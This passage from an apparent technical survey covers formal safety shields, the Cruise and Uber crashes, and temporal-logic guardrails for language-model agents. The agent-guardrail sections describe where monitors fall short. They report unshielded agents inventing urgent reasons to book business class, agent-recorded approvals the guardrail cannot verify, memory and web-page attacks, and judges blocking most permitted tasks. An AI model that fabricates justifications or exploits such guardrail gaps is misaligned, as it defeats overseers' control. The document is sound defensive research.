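The guaranteed safety is much lower than the observed safety because the proof assumes the greatest permitted risk at every step, while most permitted actions are less risky. The observed figures cannot replace a guarantee, because they come from simulations whose error rates always lay within the intervals, and they count stuck runs as safe.

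Even for an agent with perfect perception, the guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows. Scarbro and colleagues prove that such an agent fails within n steps with probability at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is 88% for λ = 10% and n = 20.

Accepting a small probability of failure causes another problem, unrelated to perception. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield can both enforce a limit on that probability and avoid interfering with every policy that obeys the limit. Suppose the limit is a 50% chance of a crash, and a robot enters room A or room B with equal probability. Each room offers a safe action and one that causes a crash. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one of the rooms stays within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always crashes. When the robot is in room A, the shield has no information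 about what the policy would do in room B. It must therefore block the dangerous action in at least one room, which interferes with a policy that takes the action only in that room and so obeys the limit.

### Failing or getting stuck

Scarbro and Mangal compared shields on four simulated tasks. Besides TaxiNet and Obstacle, they used CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, and Refuel, in which it crosses a grid without running out of fuel. The same trained controller proposed the actions for every shield. If a shield blocked an action, the agent took a random permitted action instead, and if the shield permitted none, the run counted as stuck.

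The table gives the percentage of runs that failed and the percentage that got stuck. Shields with an adjustable threshold use the value that led to the fewest failures. The "single belief" and "latest output" shields both use one estimate of each error rate, and the "latest output" shield also ignores everything before the current image.

| Shield | TaxiNet: failed / stuck | Obstacle: failed / stuck | CartPole: failed / stuck | Refuel: failed / stuck |
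|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval beliefs, envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | too slow | too slow |
| Interval beliefs, sample | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Latest output | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Support-based | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | too many sets |

The results depend mainly on how much the observations reveal about the state. In CartPole, one observation nearly identifies the state, so the simplest shield did about as well as the others. In Obstacle, 50 states produce only three different observations, and most shields got stuck in most runs. In TaxiNet, the support-based shield could not guarantee safety from any starting point, so its theorem does not apply, and it blocked almost every action. The envelope led to fewer failures than a single belief, but it cannot recover information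 missing from the camera images.

The researchers compared the conformal shield separately, using data from the earlier simulated taxiway. With 99.5% coverage, 12.5% of runs failed and 85.5% got stuck. With 95% coverage, none got stuck but 75% failed. With the envelope at its safest setting, 32% of runs failed and 46% got stuck. The single-belief shield completed the most runs, at 38%, while the conformal shield completed at most 25%.

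Which shield is best depends on what happens after the system gets stuck. An aircraft can usually stop safely on a taxiway, but not when it is about to land. Suppose a person takes over when the system gets stuck and fails with probability r. On TaxiNet, the total failure rate is then 25.5% + 21.5% × r with the envelope and 8.5% + 91.5% × r with the latest-output shield. The two are equal when r is about 24%. If the person fails less often than that, the latest-output shield leads to fewer failures, although it never completes a run by itself.

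Some shields avoid getting stuck by always allowing at least one action. Pranger and Könighofer's tool, for example, permits the least dangerous action when none meets the safety threshold. But Scarbro and colleagues point out that even the safest available action may be very unsafe, so such a shield cannot guarantee safety over a whole run.

A shield with a low threshold can also work better than a more cautious one. On Refuel, the controller using the latest-output shield with β = 0.5 completed 97% of runs, failed in 3% and never got stuck. The comparison included only shielded controllers, so it does not show how much the shield contributed to this result.

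### Which changes each shield withstands

Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. The agent may visit different states from those in the test data, for instance because the shield changes its route. Or the labeller's error rates in each state may change, for instance because of fog. The table shows when each shield's guarantee still holds.

| Shield | Agent visits different states | Error rates change |
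|---|---|---|
| Original shield | Yes, if every label is correct | Yes, if every label is still correct |
| Probabilistic logic | Only if the sensor probabilities remain accurate | Only if the sensor probabilities remain accurate |
| Support-based | Yes | Yes, unless a mistake occurs that the model excludes |
| Conformal | No, without a correction | No |
| Interval beliefs | Yes | Only if the new rates lie within the intervals |

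Researchers have developed corrections that let conformal prediction handle some changes in the states an agent visits. Scarbro and Mangal expect that a conformal shield with such corrections would still struggle when the error rates change.

Repeated mistakes like those that misled the mining robot are another risk for the interval-belief shield, which allows error rates to vary from step to step but still treats each output as new evidence. A support-based shield avoids this problem because it never removes a state merely for being unlikely.

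The intervals may also fail to cover the labeller's error rates in fog, because their width depends on the number of test images and not on how much conditions might change. Collecting 100 times as many clear-weather images would make the intervals about ten times narrower. The shield would then block fewer actions in clear weather, but a smaller change in the error rates could invalidate its guarantee. Engineers could widen the intervals to allow for fog, but they would need to know how much worse the labeller performs in it, and the shield would get stuck more often.

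## Two self-driving car crashes and a formal model of safe driving

In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco, and in 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The crashes show what a sensible rule does when one of its predicates has the wrong value, or when no predicate fits the situation. They don't disprove any theorem, because neither car had a formal proof of safety. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of driving, has proofs for its rules and a separate argument about perception errors, which assumes that different sensors rarely fail at the same time.

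### A collision classed as a side impact

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the Collision Detection Subsystem, the software that determined whether a Cruise car pulled over to clear the road after a collision or stayed where it was. The choice depended on factors such as who else was involved, whether the impact was frontal or from the side, and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car pulled over.

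On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the rest of the crash using investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The Cruise car's front bumper hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and a front wheel ran over her. The car's software registered a collision but classed it as a side impact, so it applied the rule "pull over". The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). It stopped because its software detected the wheels slipping, not because it had recognised a person.

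Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car at first accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). But tracking became intermittent two seconds before the car hit her, and the car last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact. It braked anyway because it detected occupied space ahead, a cruder predicate that does not require recognising a person. During the impact, the car's own body hid much of her from its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A side camera recorded her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. A mapping error also contributed to the car's decision to move.

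Cruise says the defect was that the subsystem could make the car pull over "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response", such as after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. The recall covered 950 copies of the software, all with the defect. Cruise updated the subsystem as the remedy, and states that a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October. The *ODI Resume* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, records that the agency closed its investigation in January 2025, after the recall and after Cruise had ceased operating.

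Road testing could easily have missed the defect. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles, according to an investigation report Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator. At Cruise's estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is between 5% and 39%.

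A more cautious rule could have prevented the dragging even with the same classifier. Because dragging a person is worse than blocking traffic, the rule could have kept the car still until there was evidence that nobody was under it. The sensors' view was blocked, so the car would have stayed where it was. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed a remote operator's approval to move, since it had recently tracked a pedestrian who had probably been hit.

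### Five seconds of changing labels

The Uber car was a modified Volvo running experimental driving software, with a human operator behind the wheel. On the night of 18 March 2018 it was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The table is based on the car's own record, as given in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

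| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
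| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The class mattered because the software used it to predict where an object would go. The software normally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane, then combined this goal with the object's earlier positions. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software disregarded the earlier positions. It therefore kept treating a woman walking across the road as a new object that was either standing still or about to follow the next lane. It did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

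The NTSB states that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. According to its *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict their path from their measured speed if it continuously classified them as pedestrians, but it never classified this woman as one.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had capped braking at 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could build up at 5 m/s³. Under these limits, a car at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, so it would have had to start braking at least 2.1 seconds before impact. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was concerned about false alarms. After that, it sounded a warning and planned a gradual slowdown, since Uber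 had not designed it to brake hard only to make a collision less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also listed three contributing failures at Uber, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Uber assessed risks inadequately, oversaw its operators ineffectively, and did too little to prevent automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The other contributing factors were that the pedestrian, who was impaired, crossed outside a crosswalk and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

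Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only make a collision less severe. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have identified the woman correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

### A wrong value and a missing case

The Cruise error was mainly a wrong value for an existing predicate, the simplest of the three kinds of labelling failure. The software distinguished frontal from side impacts, and remaining stopped was one of its possible responses. Testers can look for such errors by simulating collisions and comparing the reported type of impact with the true one. However, the characteristics named in Cruise's filing do not include whether a person is under the car, the most important fact for the rule to take into account.

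The Uber car also assigned wrong values, since it had a "pedestrian" class it could have used. Its goal labels also did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk. A confusion matrix cannot reveal this gap, because it has rows and columns only for existing labels. The gap is a fault in the world model, which should allow for everything other road users might do.

Adding a goal for jaywalkers to the vocabulary would not have helped in Tempe on its own, because the goal would have applied only to objects classified as pedestrians, and the software never classified the woman as one. Classifying her correctly and consistently might have been enough, because the software could then have used her measured speed. A tracker that kept her earlier positions regardless of her class might also have been enough, and this is close to the change Uber made.

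### The safe distance rule

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driving technology company Mobileye, introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns five common-sense rules, such as "do not hit someone from behind" and "do not cut in recklessly", into formulas. The rules are meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident. No car can avoid every accident, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop others from driving into it.

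For a car following another in the same direction, the smallest safe distance is

d = max(0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)).

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at B while the rear car accelerates at a for the whole response time and then brakes only at b. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last term is the distance the front car travels.

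Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car then needs 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 = 65.4 metres to stop and the front car needs 25, so the safe distance is about 40 metres. Once the gap is smaller than this, the rear car may accelerate by at most a during the response time and must then brake by at least b, as the formula assumes. If it has already stopped, it must not start moving while the situation is dangerous.

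Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that follows this rule never hits the car in front, provided that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises RSS in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and proves that there are no collisions along the direction of travel. A very high B makes the assumption safer, but the car must then treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which prevents normal traffic flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set values such as B.

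RSS also covers pedestrians, with different values. A car must brake for anyone who enters the road at a safe distance, even if pedestrians do not have priority. In Tempe, the Uber car was roughly 108 metres away when its radar first detected the woman, well beyond the 65 metres in the example, so with accurate perception RSS would have required it to brake. In the Cruise crash, the rule against starting to move in a dangerous situation would have kept the car still only if its software had detected that somebody was there.

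The proofs use true distances and speeds. If the front car is travelling at 15 m/s but the sensors report 20 m/s, the calculated safe distance is 11 metres too short. If the sensors miss the car, the software doesn't calculate a safe distance.

### How three sensing systems could reduce the test data

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception separately from the rules. A safety-critical miss occurs when the sensing system mistakes a dangerous situation for a safe one, and a safety-critical ghost occurs when it mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one. Their target is at most one error of either kind in a billion hours of driving. Testing this directly would take more than a billion hours of recordings, or a year's driving by 3.3 million cars.

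To avoid this, they propose three sensing subsystems built on different technologies. The car treats a situation as dangerous if at least two of them do, so a single faulty subsystem cannot cause a mistake. For every pair, they assume that

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails),

where c would be 1 for fully independent failures. If each subsystem has a probability of at most p of a miss, and likewise of a ghost, adding up the three pairs and the two kinds of mistake gives

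P(safety-critical mistake) ≤ 6cp².

With c = 1, p can be as high as about one in 77,000 for each subsystem and still meet the target of one in a billion. Testers can check that a subsystem meets this limit with around 100,000 hours of data, a ten-thousandth of the amount needed before.

The saving depends on c, and 100,000 hours of data cannot establish its value. If c were 1,000, each subsystem would still pass its own test, but the limit on mistakes would rise to one in a million hours, the rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give for fatal accidents with human drivers. At that rate, testers who ran all three subsystems together for 100,000 hours would have about a 90% chance of seeing no joint failure. Showing directly that joint failures are rarer than one in a billion hours would take about three billion hours without one, so the assumption about c replaces almost all of the data.

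### When sensors fail together

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues support the assumption with examples instead of measurements. Radar works in bad weather but can be misled by metal objects, while cameras have trouble with bad weather but not with metal objects. They argue that although fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, a camera will then tend to miss objects, while lidar will tend to report ghosts. Since they count misses and ghosts separately, these errors would not coincide. They add that a lidar reporting many ghosts would make the car drive slowly, so even a needless emergency stop would do little harm.

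A rare shared cause is enough to make c large. Suppose all failures happen in one kind of weather, which occurs in a fraction f of all hours. In that weather each subsystem fails with probability q, independently of the others. Then each fails with an overall probability of fq, and two fail together with probability fq². Dividing the second by the square of the first gives

c = fq² / (fq)² = 1/f.

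If the weather occurs in one hour in 1,000, c is 1,000, even though the subsystems are independent in that weather. The same effect made a single error table misleading for the taxiing aircraft in bright and dark conditions.

Testing each condition separately can help, but only if testers know which condition to look for. In this example, q would have to be about 1.3% for each subsystem to pass its overall test, so a few hundred hours of driving in the bad weather would probably expose the problem.

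Sensors can also share an error that has nothing to do with weather. In Tempe, radar and lidar both classified the woman as a vehicle at some point. They fed a single system rather than serving as independent channels, so this does not test the Mobileye design, but it shows that sensors using different physics can make the same mistake. A missing predicate is worse, because if none of the three subsystems can represent a person under the car, all three fail whenever someone is there, and a majority vote cannot correct the error.

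Backup systems can also interfere with each other. The Volvo in Tempe had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so these results are a best case for the backup.

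Mobileye has since moved towards two channels. *True Redundancy* describes one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that uses only radar and lidar. The production car combines both channels, which Mobileye says gives a "significantly higher mean time between failures". Each channel builds its own model of the surroundings, and Mobileye applies RSS to each separately. This removes one weakness of the Uber design, in which a single prediction program handled the data from all the sensors. Both channels still rely on the RSS assumptions, so a vehicle ahead that brakes harder than B can defeat both at once.

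With only two channels, there is no majority when they disagree. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports danger, the chance of a miss is at most cp², but the chance of a ghost can be as high as 2p. If p is one in 77,000 hours, the car could make a needless emergency response as often as about once every 38,000 hours. If the car brakes only when both channels report danger, the chance of a ghost is at most cp², but the chance of a miss can be as high as 2p.

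Mobileye also runs separate test fleets for the two channels. Testers can use these to measure how often each channel fails, but not how often both would fail at the same moment, because the two fleets do not encounter the same situations. To estimate c, testers need recordings of the same drives from both sets of sensors, including enough drives in conditions where both perform poorly.

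## Temporal-logic guardrails for language-model agents

Language-model agents, in which a language model acts by calling software tools, are in one respect an easier case for formal guarantees than self-driving cars, because many of their rules use predicates that need no learned labeller. A program that handles refunds can look up in a database who placed an order, whereas a car has to infer from sensor data whether a person is in its path. Agent-C, a guardrail for language-model agents, achieved 100% conformance in tests with simulated customers, but its rules cover only tool calls, and one of their predicates depends on how the agent itself interprets the customer's messages. Other rules, such as "do not give medical advice", concern the meaning of a text, so a language model usually has to judge whether the agent has broken them.

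### Tool calls as a trace

An agent for an online shop receives a customer's message, and its language model produces either a reply or a tool call, such as a request for the details of an order. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats. A guardrail sits between the model and the tools and records each call, with its arguments and result, in a trace. Before the next tool runs, it checks whether adding the new call to the trace would break a rule.

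The rule "no refund before an identity check" becomes

(not refund) W identity checked,

where W ("weak until") requires the left side to hold until the right side becomes true, or forever if it never does. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use the same form to make an agent check the distance of a business trip before booking it. They track each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. The refund rule likewise has to link the identity check to the owner of the order.

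### Read, computed and judged predicates

The temporal part of such a rule is exact. How far the guarantee reaches depends on where each predicate gets its truth value.

| Predicate | Type | Source of the truth value |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent is requesting a refund of $50" | Read | The tool call |
| "The order belongs to this customer" | Read | The shop's database |
| "The agent has issued at most three refunds" | Computed | A counter |
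| "The recipient's address comes from a trusted source" | Computed | Code that tracks the origin of each value |
| "The trip is urgent" | Judged | A language model that reads the task description |
| "The message gives medical advice" | Judged | A language model that reads the message |

The guardrail cannot misperceive a predicate that it reads from a tool call, because the software will execute that same call. A predicate read from a database may be wrong if the database contains mistakes, but reading it introduces no further errors.

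Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use only predicates that code can test. In one of their examples, the agent must obtain approval before a refund and may refund at most $42, so the guardrail blocks a refund of $50 even after approval. Their system, ContrAgent, can also test whether a message matches a text pattern. This test matches characters exactly, but the result may not reflect the message's meaning. For example, a search for "dose" would flag "a dose of humour" and miss "take two of these every morning".

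*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) computes labels before any tool runs. The agent first writes its whole plan as a short program. CaMeLoT turns the program into a finite set of states and applies a labelling function that records which tools the agent calls and where each value comes from. A value derived from several sources gets the label of the least trusted one. In one example, the plan reads a chat channel, has a language model extract Bob's email address from it, and sends a message to that address. A rule that permits messages only to trusted recipients would reject this plan, even if the address is correct. The label records the address's origin exactly, but the origin is only a rough guide to whether the message is safe.

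MENTOR combines all three types. Its travel policy forbids flights for distances under 500 km, and the guardrail can get the distance from the distance tool's output. The policy allows business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available. Urgency has to be interpreted, and unshielded agents often invented an urgent reason and then tried to book business class. MENTOR therefore uses a separate language model, the labeller, to turn the task description and the tools' text outputs into predicates. Anand and colleagues report that cheap commercial models and small fine-tuned ones can both do this effectively. The checks that follow are deterministic, but they rely on these predicates, so a labelling mistake can make their results wrong.

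### How Agent-C checks a tool call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C around a small rule language. Its main construct, Before(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂), has this meaning:

for every step t that calls P and satisfies φ₁, there is an earlier step t′ < t that calls P′ and satisfies φ₂.

For example, an agent may fetch an order's details only if it has already looked up the customer by email, the lookup returned a user ID, and the database lists that user as the order's owner. An alternative rule accepts a lookup by name and postcode. Other constructs require a later call (an agent that opens a file must eventually close it), require a sequence of calls, or impose a condition on every call to a tool.

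Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into first-order logic and passes them to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true. A trace τ complies with the rules Ψ if

τ ∧ Ψ is satisfiable,

which means that some continuation of the trace obeys every rule. An order lookup without an identity check fails this test because no later action can repair it. An open file passes, since the agent can still close it. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and tests again, and this time an open file fails.

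With an open-weight model, Agent-C checks tool calls during text generation. After the model generates a tool's name and arguments, Agent-C checks the arguments' types, queries the database and runs the solver. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C deletes it and has the model generate another. After a fixed number of attempts, it inserts an error message, which the model can use in its next step. Commercial providers do not expose the probabilities that this method needs, so for their models Agent-C discards the whole response if a call breaks a rule and prompts again. On retail tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, regenerating only the call completed 42.1% of tasks and regenerating the whole response completed 36.5%, both with full conformance.

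Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace complies with the rules and Agent-C returns a tool call, the trace still complies after that call. Every run that reaches the normal end marker therefore complies. The theorem does not cover runs that stop with an obligation still open, which end with a different marker. It also assumes that no other process changes the database in the meantime.

### What 100% conformance means

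The tests used τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a language model plays the customer. Kamath and colleagues count a run as conforming if its trace follows the specified policies. Utility is the share of tasks that the agent completes in a conforming run. The table gives the retail results. AgentSpec is an earlier guardrail with formal rules, and DynaGuard uses a language model to judge each call against the written policy.

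| Agent's model | Guardrail | Conformance | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

Agent-C lets through only calls that obey its rules, so it conforms in 100% of runs, as the theorem predicts. An agent that did nothing would also conform in every run, so the increase in utility for nearly every model on both sets of tasks is more informative.

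The score does not cover the shop's whole written policy, which also forbids the agent from making up information or giving subjective recommendations. Agent-C's language cannot express these rules because it has events for tool calls but none for messages to the customer.

The policy requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before the agent cancels or changes an order. To turn this into a predicate, the researchers added a tool called *action_confirmed*, which only records the approval in the trace. The agent calls this tool itself, so the predicate's truth value comes from the language model that the guardrail is supposed to constrain. Agent-C can therefore guarantee that the agent recorded an approval before the cancellation, but not that the customer gave one, because the record depends on the agent's reading of the conversation.

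A predicate can also be exact and still differ from the policy. The policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The paper's formula tests whether the refund method matches the original one or has an ID containing "gift_card". It doesn't check that the gift card exists, so the refund tool or another rule would have to do so. Kamath and colleagues nevertheless call the translation faithful.

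Kamath and colleagues also wrote 34 tasks in which the customer pursues a forbidden goal. Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden actions in five of the 17 retail tasks. With Agent-C, no model did so in any task. The theorem shows that agents obey the rules, but the evidence that the rules prevent harm comes from these 34 tasks, where "harm" means a sequence of calls that the researchers had listed as malicious for that task. If the tasks were a random sample of such requests, zero failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8%, at 95% confidence.

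Conformance scores also depend heavily on which rules researchers include. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded runs from a successor to τ-bench against 37 rules. Of the runs in which Claude 3.7 reached the right final result, 97–99% broke the rule against sending text and calling a tool in the same turn. This violates the written policy but is much less serious than refunding the wrong person.

### One refund rule with two guarantees

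Suppose a shop wants to enforce "no refund before an identity check" and can define the check in two ways.

In the database version, the predicate is true if an earlier lookup returned the user ID that owns the order. The guardrail then guarantees that no refund runs without such a lookup. This guarantee has no error rate and holds however the customer phrases the request, as long as the database is correct and every refund passes through the guardrail. It does not establish who is typing. The proof relies on the shop's decision to count matching account details as an identity check.

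In the judged version, a language model is given the conversation and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the customer has proved their identity. The guardrail now guarantees that no refund runs unless the model has output "yes". In the basic bound for learned labellers, the first term is still zero, but the second is the probability of a false "yes". Suppose the model outputs a false "yes" for 2% of customers who have not proved their identity and a false "no" for 5% of those who have. If 100 of 10,000 refund requests come from customers who have not proved their identity, we would expect two forbidden refunds and 495 wrongly refused ones.

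The temporal rule can make this worse. If the model answers again after every message, a single "yes" unlocks the refund for the rest of the conversation, just as one wrong label was enough for the mining robot to record that it had gold. Over ten messages with independent errors, the chance of at least one false "yes" is 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%, which gives about 18 forbidden refunds instead of two. If the model is instead wrong on either all ten messages or none, the figure stays at two. Testing on single messages does not show which case applies.

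The error rates may also change once the system is in use, because people who want a refund choose their own words.

The database version is certain because it replaces "has proved their identity" with a narrower condition that software can look up. Shops can often find such a substitute for identity, ownership or payment. No database field records whether an agent "gives medical advice", and a list of forbidden words is a poor replacement.

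### Weighted rules in ShieldAgent

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) accepts predicates whose truth has to be judged, and applies logic to the judgements. GPT-4o extracts rules from policy documents and writes them in temporal logic. It then splits vague predicates into more concrete ones and merges duplicates. ShieldAgent groups the rules by action, so a proposed purchase triggers only the rules about purchases.

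When the protected agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent assigns true or false to each predicate in the relevant rules. To determine these values, it can search the agent's history, ask a model a yes-or-no question or call a content-moderation service. For the searches and questions, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two small vision-language models, which accept screenshots as well as text. Once the values are assigned, code checks each rule against them.

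A broken rule does not automatically block the action. Each rule r has a learned weight θᵣ, and ShieldAgent compares two situations that differ only in whether the agent takes the action. The probability of a situation is

P = exp(sum of θᵣ over the rules it obeys) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. ShieldAgent permits the action if P(action) − P(no action) is at least ε, a threshold that the user sets.

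Suppose ShieldAgent has one rule, "a refund requires an identity check", with weight 2 and ε = 0, and no identity check has been done. Refunding breaks the rule and scores exp(0) = 1, while not refunding obeys it and scores exp(2) ≈ 7.4. The probabilities are 12% and 88%, so ShieldAgent blocks the refund. Suppose the shop has also approved the return, and a second rule with weight 3 says "an approved return requires a refund". Refunding now obeys only the second rule and scores exp(3) ≈ 20.1, while not refunding still scores 7.4. The probability of the refund rises to 73%, and ShieldAgent permits it without an identity check.

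Chen and colleagues chose weights because some extracted rules are inaccurate, and enforcing all of them strictly could cause many false alarms. With weights, however, no individual rule is guaranteed. The probabilities also do not reflect uncertainty about whether the predicates are true. If the model wrongly labels the identity check as done, the calculation treats it as done.

To test the system, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of about 3,000 recorded runs of web agents, based on 960 instructions for six websites and applications. The unsafe runs came from attacks on either the agent's memory or the web pages it visited, and human annotators reviewed the labels. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for attacks on the agent and the second for attacks on web pages.

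| Guardrail | Accuracy | False alarm rate | Broken rules identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy | 73.3% / 75.8% | 7.6% / 6.6% | 31.5% / 31.5% |
| GPT-4o with one rule at a time | 82.0% / 81.6% | 18.1% / 15.0% | 69.0% / 75.0% |
| GuardAgent, an earlier guardrail | 81.4% / 84.8% | 14.3% / 10.7% | 55.9% / 70.0% |
| ShieldAgent | 90.4% / 91.7% | 5.6% / 4.0% | 87.5% / 92.7% |

ShieldAgent scored best on every measure, but these figures do not separately measure how well it labels predicates. A wrong verdict may come from a badly extracted rule, a wrong truth value or an unsuitable weight.

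If only one run in 1,000 were unsafe in ordinary use and ShieldAgent caught every unsafe run, a false alarm rate of 5.6% would still produce about 56 false alarms for each correct one. Chen and colleagues also had ShieldAgent supervise a web agent while the agent worked. The share of completed tasks that complied with the policy rose from 46.8% to 65.3% on a shopping site and from 22.8% to 50.7% on GitLab, a platform for software projects, so about half of the completed GitLab tasks still broke the policy.

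### How reliably models judge policies

Given the whole policy, GPT-4o judged about three quarters of the runs correctly but identified fewer than a third of the broken rules, which shows that a model can detect a violation without identifying the rule that was broken. Checking one rule at a time more than doubled both the share of broken rules it found and the false alarm rate. The rise in false alarms is expected, because flagging any single rule marks the whole run as a violation. With 50 rules and independent errors, a false alarm rate of 0.4% per rule produces a rate of about 18% per run.

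Judges that block too much can make an agent useless. Xiao and colleagues compared four arrangements on SOPBench, which tests whether agents follow operating procedures in seven areas, including banking and healthcare. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Arrangement | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
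| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent (predicates tested by code) | 90% | 98% |

The judge blocked as many forbidden tasks as the code did, but it also blocked most of the permitted ones. Longer procedures lowered the completion rate of the agent that had to apply them itself, from 87% for the permitted tasks with the fewest constraints to 18% for those with ten or more.

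SOPBench favours code because its procedures consist of conditions that software can check. R-Judge, a set of 571 recorded agent runs, covers a wider range of risks, and evaluators decide whether each run was unsafe. On the F1 score, GPT-4o reached 74.4%, human evaluators about 89% and ContrAgent 91.8%. ContrAgent still missed 13% of the unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues describe these misses as "semantic rather than procedural", meaning that no test of the tool calls could have revealed them. AgentAuditor, which combines a Gemini 2 judge with a memory of earlier cases, scored higher than ContrAgent, so a judge with this kind of support can outperform code on this task.

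The score of 89% for people also makes a model's score harder to interpret, because some of the model's "errors" against the official labels may be cases on which careful readers disagree. Some predicates have no common scale. Professional fact-checkers label claims on a six-point scale, on a five-point scale that ends in "uncheckable" or in free text, and Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, note that no agreed mapping between these labels exists. The designer of a guardrail for "the message contains a false claim" would have to choose one standard, and the guardrail's measured accuracy would apply only to that standard. Kekatos and colleagues add that automated fact-checkers generally do not indicate whether they would judge the same claim differently if it were reworded. Testers can check this for any judged predicate by rewording the messages in a test set and counting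 how often the verdict changes.

Most models in these comparisons date from 2024 and 2025. Current models probably judge policies better, but testers still have to measure their error rates.

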